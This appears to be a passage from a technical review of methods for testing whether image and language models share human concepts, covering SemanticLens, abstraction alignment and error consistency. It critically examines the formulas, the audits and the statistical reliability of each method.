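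They then clustered the relevance of the network's internal channels instead of pixels, keeping only the highest value for each channel, which discards position. The ruler pictures now formed a cluster, which answers the objection about location, at least for rulers. This is not an independent check on SpRAy, because Lapuschkin is a co-author, and the researchers already knew about both artefacts.

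Discarding position doesn't help with a shortcut that is too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues added artificial timestamps to pictures of disease in a collection of gastrointestinal images, and report that a shortcut this common may not appear as an outlier. If nearly every picture in a class has a timestamp, relying on the timestamp is the model's normal behaviour for that class. They suggest examining the typical strategies for each class as well as the unusual ones.

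An unusual cluster can also be mistaken for a shortcut when it reflects a good strategy that the model rarely needs, such as recognising an uncommon form of a disease. Pahde and colleagues accept that a domain expert often has to decide which it is. They save labelling time by fitting a direction in the network's internal activations to a few confirmed examples and using it to rank the remaining pictures for inspection. Someone still has to recognise the first examples as a shortcut.

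### Comparing neurons with a list of concepts

With SemanticLens, the user names the concepts first, listing those the model ought to use and those it ought not to, and the program searches for both inside the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which comes from the same Berlin institute as SpRAy.

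For each neuron, the program collects the pictures that activate it most strongly and crops them to the part responsible for the activation. For ImageNet, 30 pictures per neuron were enough for a stable result. The program then passes the crops through CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures with captions, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. The average of the crops' vectors, $\vartheta_k$, represents neuron *k*. CLIP also turns a phrase such as "palm tree" into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and $\vartheta_k$ measures how well the phrase fits the neuron.

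Each neuron gets a score for the valid list and a score for the spurious list. The spurious score is

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{s}\,\{\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)\},$$

where *s* runs over the unwanted concepts and $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is a baseline, such as the vector for a caption template with no concept filled in. The valid score uses the other list in the same way. Suppose a neuron's cosine is 0.27 with "palm tree", 0.20 with "curved horns" and 0.22 with the empty template. Its spurious score is 0.05 and its valid score is −0.02, so it fits the unwanted concept better than an empty caption, and the wanted one worse.

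The subtraction doesn't change which concept on a list fits a neuron best, because it takes the same amount off every entry. It sets a zero point, so a neuron that resembles nothing on the list isn't labelled just because one entry has to rank first. Taking the maximum has a drawback, because adding concepts to a list can raise a neuron's score but never lower it. An auditor who lists 50 valid concepts and three spurious ones may therefore get a more reassuring picture than an auditor whose two lists are the same length.

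A neuron can represent palm trees without affecting the answer "ox", so the program also calculates how relevant each neuron is to the class. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their valid concepts for "ox" included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some of the relevant neurons matched these concepts, but others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person", which appear with oxen in the dataset because many of the pictures show farm work.

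They then generated pictures that contained the unwanted features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for these and for real ox pictures. With one unwanted feature at a time, the real picture scored higher in more than 98% of pairs. With all three together, it did so in 91% of pairs, and the network ranked "ox" in its top five of 1,000 classes for over half of the generated pictures. The features clearly push the network towards "ox", though the generated pictures rarely score as high as real ones. But a generated scene differs from a real photograph in many ways at once, so this test isolates the cause less well than pasting a tag onto a car.

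Dreyer and colleagues also checked 26 other classes and found spurious or background concepts among the relevant neurons in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". However, they report the highest relevance that each neuron reached on the test set, so a neuron that mattered a great deal in a single picture would stand out as much as one that mattered in all of them.

### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

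The dermatologist who tried *Shared Interest* rejected a skin-lesion classifier because of its saliency maps. Dreyer and colleagues studied a similar model, a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish melanoma from other diagnoses. They went further by trying to remove the model's shortcuts and then checking whether the shortcuts were gone. They used a dataset of 25,331 images and a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

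The valid list included signs that dermatologists look for, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil. The spurious list came from earlier studies and included hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Neurons that matched red skin and blue plasters were highly relevant to the answer "not melanoma", while those that matched rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

The researchers then tried two remedies. They switched off the neurons they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the network's penultimate layer. Separately, they removed training pictures with artefacts and retrained the network with hand-made artefacts pasted onto pictures at random, so that the artefacts no longer indicated either answer. Both remedies improved accuracy on test pictures without artefacts, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

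They also pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into clean test pictures, and gave others a reddish tint. Switching off the 40 neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes. The tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect.

This is strong evidence that the labelled neurons were not the only ones carrying the shortcut. Information about red skin has to pass through the penultimate layer to reach the answer, so the other 472 neurons must still have carried much of it. Some of them may have been labelled with valid concepts, or not labelled at all. Without the pasted artefacts, the small gain on clean pictures could easily have been mistaken for a repair.

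### Missing entries and borrowed similarity

Checking neurons against a list of concepts can find only what someone put on the list. Dreyer and colleagues reply that SemanticLens also reports relevant neurons that match no entry, which a person can then inspect. They first found the palm trees and the Indian farmers in the ox pictures this way, and then added them to the spurious list. This is a reasonable answer, but it brings back the manual inspection the method was supposed to avoid.

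Some neurons are hard to name even then. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in the network's third block as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and later trace "Indian person" to a neuron with the same number in the same block. This may be a mistake, or the neuron may respond to both. When a neuron has two roles, averaging the vectors of its pictures blurs the roles together. If half of the pictures had one vector and half had another at right angles to it, the average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. Dreyer and colleagues found that VGG-16 has several neurons with more than one role, which lowers its alignment scores.

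An unmatched concept is also ambiguous. No neuron in the ResNet-50 matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and Dreyer and colleagues take this as a gap in what the network has learned. The gap could also be in CLIP, if it doesn't distinguish the breeds well. Every score depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which may not reflect the distinctions that the network under study uses. For example, the researchers note that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish are close in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

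Dreyer and colleagues tested whether CLIP's similarity scores match human judgement by showing sets of ImageNet crops to more than 200 paid online workers. The workers judged how clear, how mixed and how similar the sets were, and their judgements correlated with the computed measures at above 0.74. Newer versions of CLIP agreed better with people on similarity. These results support using CLIP to compare everyday objects, but they give little support for its use in the skin-cancer audit, which involved a different version of CLIP and concepts that few online workers would recognise.

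## Comparing a model's confusions with a human taxonomy

A plain list of concepts, like the ones for SemanticLens, can't record how they are related, such as that oaks and maples are both trees. Boggust and colleagues developed abstraction alignment to test whether a model has learned such relationships, using the answers that the model came close to giving. If a network gives oak, maple and willow similar probabilities for a photograph, its uncertainty fits the human category of trees, whereas uncertainty between a mushroom and an elephant doesn't fit, even if both are grey. The method assumes that a model tends to confuse the concepts it represents as similar.

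### Adding up probabilities from leaf to root

The human reference is an abstraction graph, a taxonomy that links each concept to the more general concepts above it. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, comes with such a graph. Its 121 nodes are 100 classes, 20 superclasses of five classes each, and a root.

An analyst first matches each of the model's possible outputs to a node in the taxonomy. For each input, every matched node gets the model's probability for that output. The program then works up from the lowest level, adding each node's value to its parents' values, so "flower" gets the total probability of orchid, poppy, rose, sunflower and tulip.

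Adding probabilities up the taxonomy is straightforward when every concept has one parent, as in CIFAR-100, but in WordNet a concept can have several parents. If two of those parents share a parent of their own, the published procedure counts the concept's probability twice there.

### Three measures

Abstraction match is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when we move up a level. It uses entropy, $H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v \ln v$, which is 0 when one node has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread. If $V_{i,h}$ contains the node values for input *i* at the lower level *h*, and $V_{i,g}$ those at the higher level *g*, the match over a dataset *D* is

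$$M(l_g, l_h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \left[ H(V_{i,h}) - H(V_{i,g}) \right].$$

Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The entropy is 0.95. If all three are trees, "tree" has a probability of 100%, the entropy one level up is 0, and the match is 0.95. If they belong to three different superclasses, the entropy one level up is still 0.95 and the match is 0. If the 60% class belongs to one superclass and the two 20% classes belong to another, the entropy one level up is 0.67 and the match is about 0.28.

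The measure does not correct for chance. A network that gave all 100 classes a probability of 1% would have an entropy of 4.61 at the class level and 3.00 at the superclass level. Its match would be 1.61, the highest possible score in this taxonomy, although it had learned nothing. The program's interface reduces this problem by showing the percentage of entropy that disappears at the superclass level, which would be 35% for this network and 100% for the three trees. But this network would still get 35% if someone shuffled the classes among the superclasses at random, so a percentage needs to be compared with the percentages from shuffled taxonomies.

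Concept co-confusion measures how often a model divides its probability between two particular concepts, *k* and *l*:

$$C(n_k, n_l) = \frac{\sum_{i} H([v_{ik}, v_{il}])}{\sum_{i} H([0.5, 0.5])}.$$

For a single input, values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.97, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. However, values of 0.4 and 0 give 0.53, so a pair can score fairly high even if the model never gives the second concept any probability. Rescaling the two values to add up to 1 would fix this, but then a pair with probabilities of 0.001 each would get the maximum score. It is therefore worth checking the underlying probabilities of any surprising pair.

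Subgraph preference compares two sets of concepts, $s_a$ and $s_b$. It is the proportion of inputs for which the most probable concept in the first set beats the most probable concept in the second:

$$P(s_a, s_b) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{k \in s_a} v_{ik} > \max_{k \in s_b} v_{ik}\right].$$

### Mistakes of a small image classifier

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to ResNet20, a small image network that they trained on CIFAR-100. It classified 67.7% of the test images correctly. The network was confident in a single class, or in a single superclass once the probabilities of its classes were added up, for nearly half of all test images but only 18% of its mistakes. It spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts for about a quarter of all images and half of its mistakes. They conclude that most of the mistakes were not harmless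 mix-ups between similar classes.

These figures imply an error rate of roughly 12% in the first group and 65% in the second. Some of that difference would probably appear with any taxonomy, because networks that spread their probability widely make more mistakes. The 18% can also include serious errors, since a network that classified an apple as a motorcycle with full confidence would meet the condition.

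The results varied by category. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the network's predictions under "people" removed 74% of the entropy. "Trees" also accounted for much of the network's uncertainty, but "non-insect invertebrates", "medium mammals" and the second of two vehicle categories did not. CIFAR-100 has two vehicle categories only because every superclass must have exactly five members. Streetcars are in one with rockets and lawnmowers, while buses and trains are in the other. A network that confuses a streetcar with a bus therefore gets a lower score, even though most people would find the mistake reasonable.

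### Sharks, whales and dolphins

For one test image, the network divided its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. To someone looking at the photograph, these are all large sea animals, but CIFAR-100 puts sharks under "fish" and the other two under "aquatic mammals". If shark had the 60%, the match would be only 0.28. Boggust and colleagues point out that zoological differences such as gills and blowholes are hardly visible in a 32 × 32 pixel picture.

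People also confuse classes from different superclasses. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. The workers chose the wrong class for 40.2% of the images and the wrong superclass for 25.6%, so almost two thirds of their mistakes crossed a superclass boundary and count as misaligned under this taxonomy. They often confused sharks, whales, dolphins and trout, and about 20% of the snake and worm images got the other animal's label.

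The human figures aren't directly comparable with the network's 18%. The workers had to choose a superclass first, they were paid by the batch, and only one person labelled each picture. The superclasses also differed slightly, because Wei and colleagues had redrawn some of them, moving streetcars in with buses and trains. Still, it would be odd to count a confusion against a network when people who see the same picture share it.

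Even in people, this confusion has more than one cause. Wei and colleagues mention both the low resolution and the workers' lack of biological knowledge. Someone who classifies a dolphin as a fish may have mistaken it for a shark, or may have recognised it without knowing that dolphins are mammals, and their concept differs from a zoologist's only in the second case.

Whether the network or the taxonomy needs fixing depends on what the model is for. A marine biologist may need a model that separates fish from mammals, and Boggust and colleagues suggest training such a model on more detailed photographs or adding information about the animals. If grouping animals by visual similarity is enough, they suggest changing the taxonomy instead. This is reasonable, but redrawing a taxonomy to fit a model's confusions will raise the model's score whatever it has learned. The new categories should come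 from people, or at least be tested on a different model.

Larger taxonomies have the same problem. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel of experts reviewed 378 mistakes by a highly accurate ImageNet classifier. When the right and wrong labels shared a parent in WordNet, the panel judged 80.9% of the mistakes to be fine-grained, so WordNet mostly matches the experts' judgement for closely related labels. But WordNet puts "goblet" and "vase" four steps apart, and the panel also judged a mix-up between them to be fine-grained.

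Experts may disagree about a taxonomy. Boggust and colleagues note that doctors organise diseases differently depending on training and experience. A taxonomy also treats membership as all or nothing, whereas people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. Many fields have no suitable taxonomy, and relying on existing ones may favour people whose knowledge is easiest to formalise.

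### Specific and general answers from language models

A language model asked for Claude Monet's profession could answer "painter", "artist" or "worker". All three are true, but "worker" is not very useful. Researchers usually test a model's specificity by comparing the probabilities it gives to one specific answer and one general answer. Boggust and colleagues used WordNet to include many more answers. Their WordNet graph for occupations alone contained over 1,500 concepts on nine levels.

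They tested five older language models (two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2) on sentences with a missing occupation, location or birthplace. The results for the larger BERT model were:

| Task | Labelled specific answer beats labelled general one | Any answer at or below the specific label beats any above it | Any correct answer beats any other answer on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 71.8% | 82.4% | 1.2% |
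| Location | 42.4% | 97.0% | 27.4% |
| Birthplace | 56.5% | 99.7% | 25.9% |

Boggust and colleagues take the second column of results as evidence that the usual test underestimates how strongly models prefer specific answers. But the two columns are hard to reconcile. In 43% of the birthplace sentences, the model didn't prefer the labelled specific place to the labelled general one, yet in 99.7% it preferred some place at or below the specific label to everything above it. If the general label is one of the concepts above, the model must have preferred a still narrower place to the general label in more than 40% of cases. It seems more likely that the graph often lacks the general label or doesn't link it to the specific one. The researchers note that WordNet is not a complete list of places.

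The third column compares a few correct answers with every other word on the task. Only the most probable word in each set counts, so the correct answers lose if even one of hundreds of wrong occupations is more probable than all of them. The low figures show that the model's most probable answer is usually wrong, but the comparison favours the larger set. Rankings can still be informative because the sets are the same for every model. On occupations, GPT-2 was the least accurate of the five models, measured by how often the specific label was among its top ten words, but it had the highest score in the third column, at 16.8%.

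Three language-model researchers also explored the occupation results. In one case, the model's top answer for a composer was "photographer", which the usual test would mark as wrong. Adding up the probabilities showed that all the alternatives were kinds of artist. One researcher suggested that a model could answer with the most specific concept whose total probability exceeds a threshold, which in this case would give the correct answer "artist".

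Another researcher was surprised by the high co-confusion of "lawyer" and "painter", and the group suspected that odd co-occurrences in the training text caused it. That hypothesis needs to be tested in the text itself, especially given how the co-confusion formula behaves. The group also noticed that "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 sentences, which one of them attributed to phrases such as "she is a professional". But a language model gives every word at least a little probability, and this method also adds the probability of every occupation below "professional" in the taxonomy to its total, so a high total is weak evidence that the word itself is overused.

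### An audit of diagnosis codes

The third study examined labels assigned by people, with no model involved. Boggust and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records in which medical coders have labelled each patient's notes with codes for diseases and procedures. They compared these labels with the taxonomy the codes come from, the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's classification (ICD-9), which has 21,116 nodes on seven levels. Each node's value was the number of codes at or below it that a coder had given to a patient's notes. They calculated these values for 3,372 sets of notes and showed the results to two professional coders and two people who oversee the use of the codes at national health organisations.

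The experts found the mix of codes plausible for a large hospital, with many heart and metabolic diseases. But there were few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. The experts were also concerned about how often coders had used catch-all codes such as "other and unspecified anemias". One coder called this "a no, no", because insurers want the most specific code and a good coder would ask the doctor for more information.

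The taxonomy caused part of the problem, since ICD-9 has a catch-all code for many diseases. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the tenth revision. The experts had therefore used the method to find a real problem that the organisation already knew about.

Co-confusion has a different meaning for medical codes because a patient can have several diseases at once, whereas a photograph of one animal can't show both a shark and a dolphin. Diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, often occur together. Two codes from distant branches may have a high score for this reason, so the score isn't evidence of confusion.

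The two studies with experts had seven participants in total, and the interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Boggust and colleagues say that the studies were exploratory and did not compare the method with any alternative. It is therefore unclear whether the experts would have found the same problems with a simple table of code frequencies.

### Does confusion reveal concepts?

A fully confident model has no entropy at any level, so its match is always 0, the same score as a model that splits its probability between three unrelated superclasses. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure alignment when a model is confidently correct. This limitation matters more as models improve, because more accurate classifiers usually put less probability on wrong answers.

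When a model is confidently wrong, one can still measure how far its answer was from the right one. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) uses the height of the lowest category that contains both answers. In CIFAR-100, this is 1 for an oak labelled as a maple and 2 for an oak labelled as a rocket. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) proposes using a similar distance in WordNet to predict how well a classifier will do on new kinds of images. The average severity of mistakes can be misleading on its own. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) points out that a model that gets every image wrong but always picks a similar class scores better on this measure than a model whose only mistake is labelling a maple as a rocket.

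Calibration, or adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy, also changes the abstraction match. A common method is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This never changes which class comes first, so two networks could give the same answer to every image and still have different abstraction matches. Halving the raw scores behind the 60/20/20 split turns it into about 46/27/27, and doubling them turns it into 82/9/9. For three trees, the match would be 1.06 after halving and 0.60 after doubling. Reporting the match as a percentage of entropy removes this difference for the trees, but not for the shark, whale and dolphin. If shark is the top class, the share of entropy that disappears is 29% originally, 35% after halving and 21% after doubling.

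Training choices can have a similar effect. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 100% for the right class with, for example, 90%, and divides the other 10% equally among all the classes. A CIFAR-100 network that reproduced these targets exactly would always be right, but grouping its predictions into superclasses would remove only 24% of their entropy. Real networks don't reproduce the targets exactly, and researchers disagree about how much information they lose. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that smoothing erases much of the information in the raw scores about how an image resembles other classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) replies that the relationships between classes survive, and that similar classes become easier to tell apart. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found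 both the loss of information and the greater distance between similar classes, such as miniature and standard poodles. Either effect could change the confusions that abstraction alignment measures.

Finally, the confusion may come from the image. A blurred photograph could leave a zoologist unsure whether it shows a shark or a dolphin. Or a photograph may contain two things. Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish that were officially labelled "flatfish" but that workers tended to label "man". A network that split its probability between the two would look misaligned, although both answers are correct.

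Boggust and colleagues reply that the uncertainty reflects the model's understanding, whatever its source. This is a good argument if the goal is to predict how the model will behave on similar images, but the source matters a great deal when finding out whether the model shares a concept. To test whether a confusion came from the image, one could show the model a sharper photograph of the same animal and see whether the confusion disappears.

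### Asking a model about every level

Researchers can ask newer models about each level of a taxonomy directly, which also works when the models are confident. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) wrote roughly a million multiple-choice questions for models that take both images and text, each with four options from the same level. They compared accuracy at the most specific level with hierarchical consistency, the percentage of images for which the model was right at every level.

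OpenAI's GPT-4o named 62.95% of plants correctly at the most specific level but was right at every level for only 35.53%. For birds, the two figures were much closer, at 87.25% and 81.96%. The test itself may produce part of these gaps. With four options, a model that guessed whenever it didn't recognise a plant would get a quarter of those guesses right, which could account for up to 12 of the 27 percentage points. And a model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with independent mistakes, would be right at all six only 53% of the time. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) likewise cautions that this kind of measure may be too strict.

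Guessing can't explain the results for man-made objects, where GPT-4o scored 86.05% at the most specific level but 27.57% for consistency. None of the other 14 models exceeded 27% consistency on these objects. The models may lack the general concepts. Alternatively, few people may use the intermediate categories, which come from WordNet. Asking people the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

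A model can also get a species right and its wider groups wrong. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognised toyon, a Californian shrub, but got its order, family or genus wrong. Many gardeners could make the same mistake, so it may reflect a gap in botanical knowledge more than a failure to recognise the plant.

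On average, though, models do better with broad groups. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models averaged 72.5% for phylum, 54.5% for class, 24.7% for genus and 12.3% for species. The phylum score overstates the models' ability, because a rule that ignores the image also does well at that level. The models closed 45.0% of the gap between the rule's score and a perfect score for phylum, and 49.4% for class. These figures imply that the rule scores about 50% for phylum and 10% for class. Three of the models did worse than the rule for phylum.

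A model may contain the hierarchy even when its answers are wrong. Tan and colleagues found enough information about the hierarchy in the internal representations of open models, but the models failed to use it in their answers. This is a problem for abstraction alignment, which relies on outputs alone. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future versions could examine the model's internals.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares WordNet with the internal representations of LLaMA-3 language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The two matched more closely for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition. The paper suggests this is because physical things have concrete attributes, such as shape and habitat, that a model can encode more directly. Another possibility is that people agree less about how to classify events and thoughts, which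 would make WordNet a weaker human reference for them.

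## Whether models and people fail on the same images

Abstraction alignment measures which categories a model confuses. Error consistency, written κ, measures whether two systems get the same images right and wrong, regardless of which wrong answers they give. A model and a person who each recognise 75% of a set of images could fail on exactly the same quarter of them or on entirely different images. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. They took this aim from David Green, who argued in the 1960s that research on perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just the average response.

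### From overlap to κ

Both systems answer the same *n* images, and the researcher marks every answer right or wrong. The observed overlap, $c_{obs}$, is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. Some overlap would occur even if the two had nothing in common. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on a share $p_i p_j$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. The expected overlap is therefore

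$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j),$$

and κ is the excess over this value, divided by the excess that a perfect overlap would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

In the 2020 experiments, the average person recognised 75% of the black silhouettes and ResNet-50 recognised 54%. The expected overlap is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If the observed overlap were 0.58, κ would be 0.06/0.48 = 0.125. A κ of that size could be due to chance, because with only 160 silhouettes, two independent answerers with these accuracies would get a κ between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of experiments.

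High accuracy also makes κ sensitive to small changes in overlap. When both systems are 95% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is 90.5%. An observed overlap of 93% then gives a κ of 0.26, while 95% gives 0.47. On a test of 100 images, two images are therefore the difference between modest and substantial agreement.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks, from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper designs, all trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. For the networks, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. They used three sets of manipulated images: 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.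 In the accuracies below, a cue-conflict answer counts as right if it matches the shape.

On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different depths. Agreement between networks and people was little better than chance on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings, and it was no higher for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. On the cue-conflict images, AlexNet's κ with people was 0.080, slightly above ResNet-50's 0.068. Agreement with people increased with ImageNet accuracy only on the silhouettes.

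Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections. Its developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. On the cue-conflict images, its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, which has no such feedback. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the convolutional networks very probably use different strategies.

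### Unequal accuracy limits κ

The conclusion about strategies is plausible, but κ is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The networks were much less accurate than people on two of the three sets, and this alone keeps κ low. If one system is right more often than the other, they have to disagree on at least the difference, so

$$c_{obs} \le 1 - |p_i - p_j|.$$

On the cue-conflict images, people averaged 77.5% and ResNet-50 got 18%. The overlap could therefore be at most 0.405, and chance alone would give 0.324. This caps κ at about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 was more than half the maximum. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and the sixteen networks 23%, which caps κ at about 0.08. So κ was close to zero on the two sets where the accuracy gap kept it from being much higher.

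The human–human value of 0.331 on cue-conflict images is not limited in this way, because people have similar accuracies. The high values between networks are not limited in this way either. On silhouettes, people and networks were closer in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues give 54% as the average for all sixteen networks, but the accuracies they list average 45%, and 54% is the figure for ResNet-50. The cap on κ for ResNet-50 is 0.56, which leaves much more room for agreement.

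Accuracy alone is enough to show that the networks did not behave like people, since a network got 18% of images right by shape and people got 77.5%. When researchers trained networks to rely more on shape, κ with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195 as the share of decisions that followed shape over texture rose from 21.4% to 81.4%. Some of that increase in κ probably comes from accuracy, because a network that relies on shape gets more of these images right, which raises the maximum possible κ.

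Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read κ. Suppose a model copies a person's result (right or wrong) on some share of the images, $p_{copy}$, and answers the rest independently. If the two have equal accuracies, κ is simply $p_{copy}$. Otherwise,

$$\kappa = p_{copy} \cdot \frac{1 - \left[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right]}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

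where $p_i$ is the person's accuracy. In the silhouette example, the fraction is 0.375/0.48 = 0.78, so a κ of 0.125 corresponds to copying 16% of the person's results. We can check this: a model that copied 16% and was right on half of the rest would be right 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 54% of the time, and would overlap with the person on 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58% of images.

The networks don't actually copy people, but the formula is useful because it separates the effect of shared results from that of mismatched accuracy. If people are right exactly half the time, the fraction equals 1 and κ is the share of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend 50% human accuracy when comparing people with several models of different accuracies, although they generally advise aiming for about 75%, partly to keep people motivated.

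They also prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the two systems is always right. If someone recognised every silhouette when given plenty of time, their κ with their own hurried answers would be 0. Zero error consistency therefore implies different strategies only if both systems make enough mistakes for a shared pattern to be visible, though Geirhos and colleagues state the implication without this condition.

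### Sampling error

Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. They draw images at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, recalculate κ, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. With 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in a widely used benchmark. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and advise against accuracies above 90%. With few images and very high accuracy, κ also tends to come out too low, because some samples contain no mistakes by one of the systems and therefore give a κ of 0.

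The model-vs-human benchmark has 17 kinds of altered images, most of which were shown to four to six people. Klein and colleagues recalculated its results for 52 models and still found that people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. They could not confirm most of the differences between individual models, since each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

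The overall order was fairly stable, though, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones. This means that two models had about a 94% chance of keeping their order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues interpret it, because τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. So it is reasonable to trust that models at the top of the list are more human-like than those at the bottom, but not to put much weight on exact positions, such as which model came fifth. In Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, the data were insufficient to determine which of the top ten models came second on error consistency.

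### Forty-five models and 80 silhouettes

The 2020 networks were too inaccurate on most of the manipulated images for a fair comparison with people, but newer models are accurate enough. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models: 15 image encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to recognise silhouettes, count the colours in a scatterplot, and choose the odd one out from three colours and from three objects.

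κ could be calculated only for the silhouettes, because only they have both a correct answer and a record of which people got it wrong. The models were compared with the ten people from the earlier experiments. Athreya and Malladi tested the models on 80 of the 160 silhouettes and used the other 80 to fit a simple classifier on top of each encoder. Fitting the classifiers on silhouettes probably explains much of ResNet-50's improvement, from 54% in 2020 to 73.8%.

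Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them reached the human–human ceiling, the average κ between two people. A selection of the results:

| System | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 (between people) |
| ViT-B/16 (image transformer) | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| SigLIP (trained on images and text) | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 75.0% | 0.453 |
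| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 are the most informative pair to compare because they have the same accuracy. Unequal accuracy therefore can't explain why κ is 0.218 for ViT-B/16 and 0.510 for GPT-5.5. Unless the gap is due to chance, the silhouettes GPT-5.5 gets wrong match the ones people get wrong much more closely.

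The study's title is misleading, because more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like mistakes (the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38). Accuracy was still a poor guide to κ. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 had a κ below the ceiling, and their median κ was 78% of it.

Eighty images is a small test. By the usual square-root rule, an interval 0.2 wide with 400 images would be about 0.45 wide with 80. Comparing a model with ten people instead of one narrows the interval somewhat, but doesn't add images. Claude Opus 4.6 got 18 of the 80 wrong. If it had got one more silhouette right, and all ten people had missed that one, its κ would have dropped from 0.589 to about 0.55. GPT-5.4-Pro is only 0.004 above the ceiling. Picking the top four of 45 noisy scores also favours models that scored high by chance.

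Athreya and Malladi therefore claim only parity with people, and they note that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling. The drop from 0.589 to 0.329 between successive versions of Claude Opus could reflect a change in training or could mostly disappear on another set of silhouettes.

The accuracy result is also uncertain. Only 13 of the 34 models have a 95% interval entirely above the people's accuracy of 71.9%. The people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second, whereas the models had no such limit, so some of the human mistakes may be due to the short viewing time.

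The ceiling comes from comparing pairs of individuals, while each model is compared with the average of the whole group, which is less noisy. This difference could make the ceiling too low, so Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the average of the other nine. The mean was 0.487, almost the same as before, and individual scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore near the top of the human range but within it.

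The silhouettes have been public for years, so closed models may have seen them in training. But a model that had memorised the answers would also correctly label the silhouettes that people get wrong, which would lower its κ. Contamination would therefore explain high accuracy better than it would explain the four high κ values.

Even if those values are right, they may not carry over to other kinds of perception. The models' rankings on the four tasks correlated with each other at only 0.15 to 0.62. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement, since the counting task had just 40 scatterplots, but a model that did well on one task could easily be mediocre on another.

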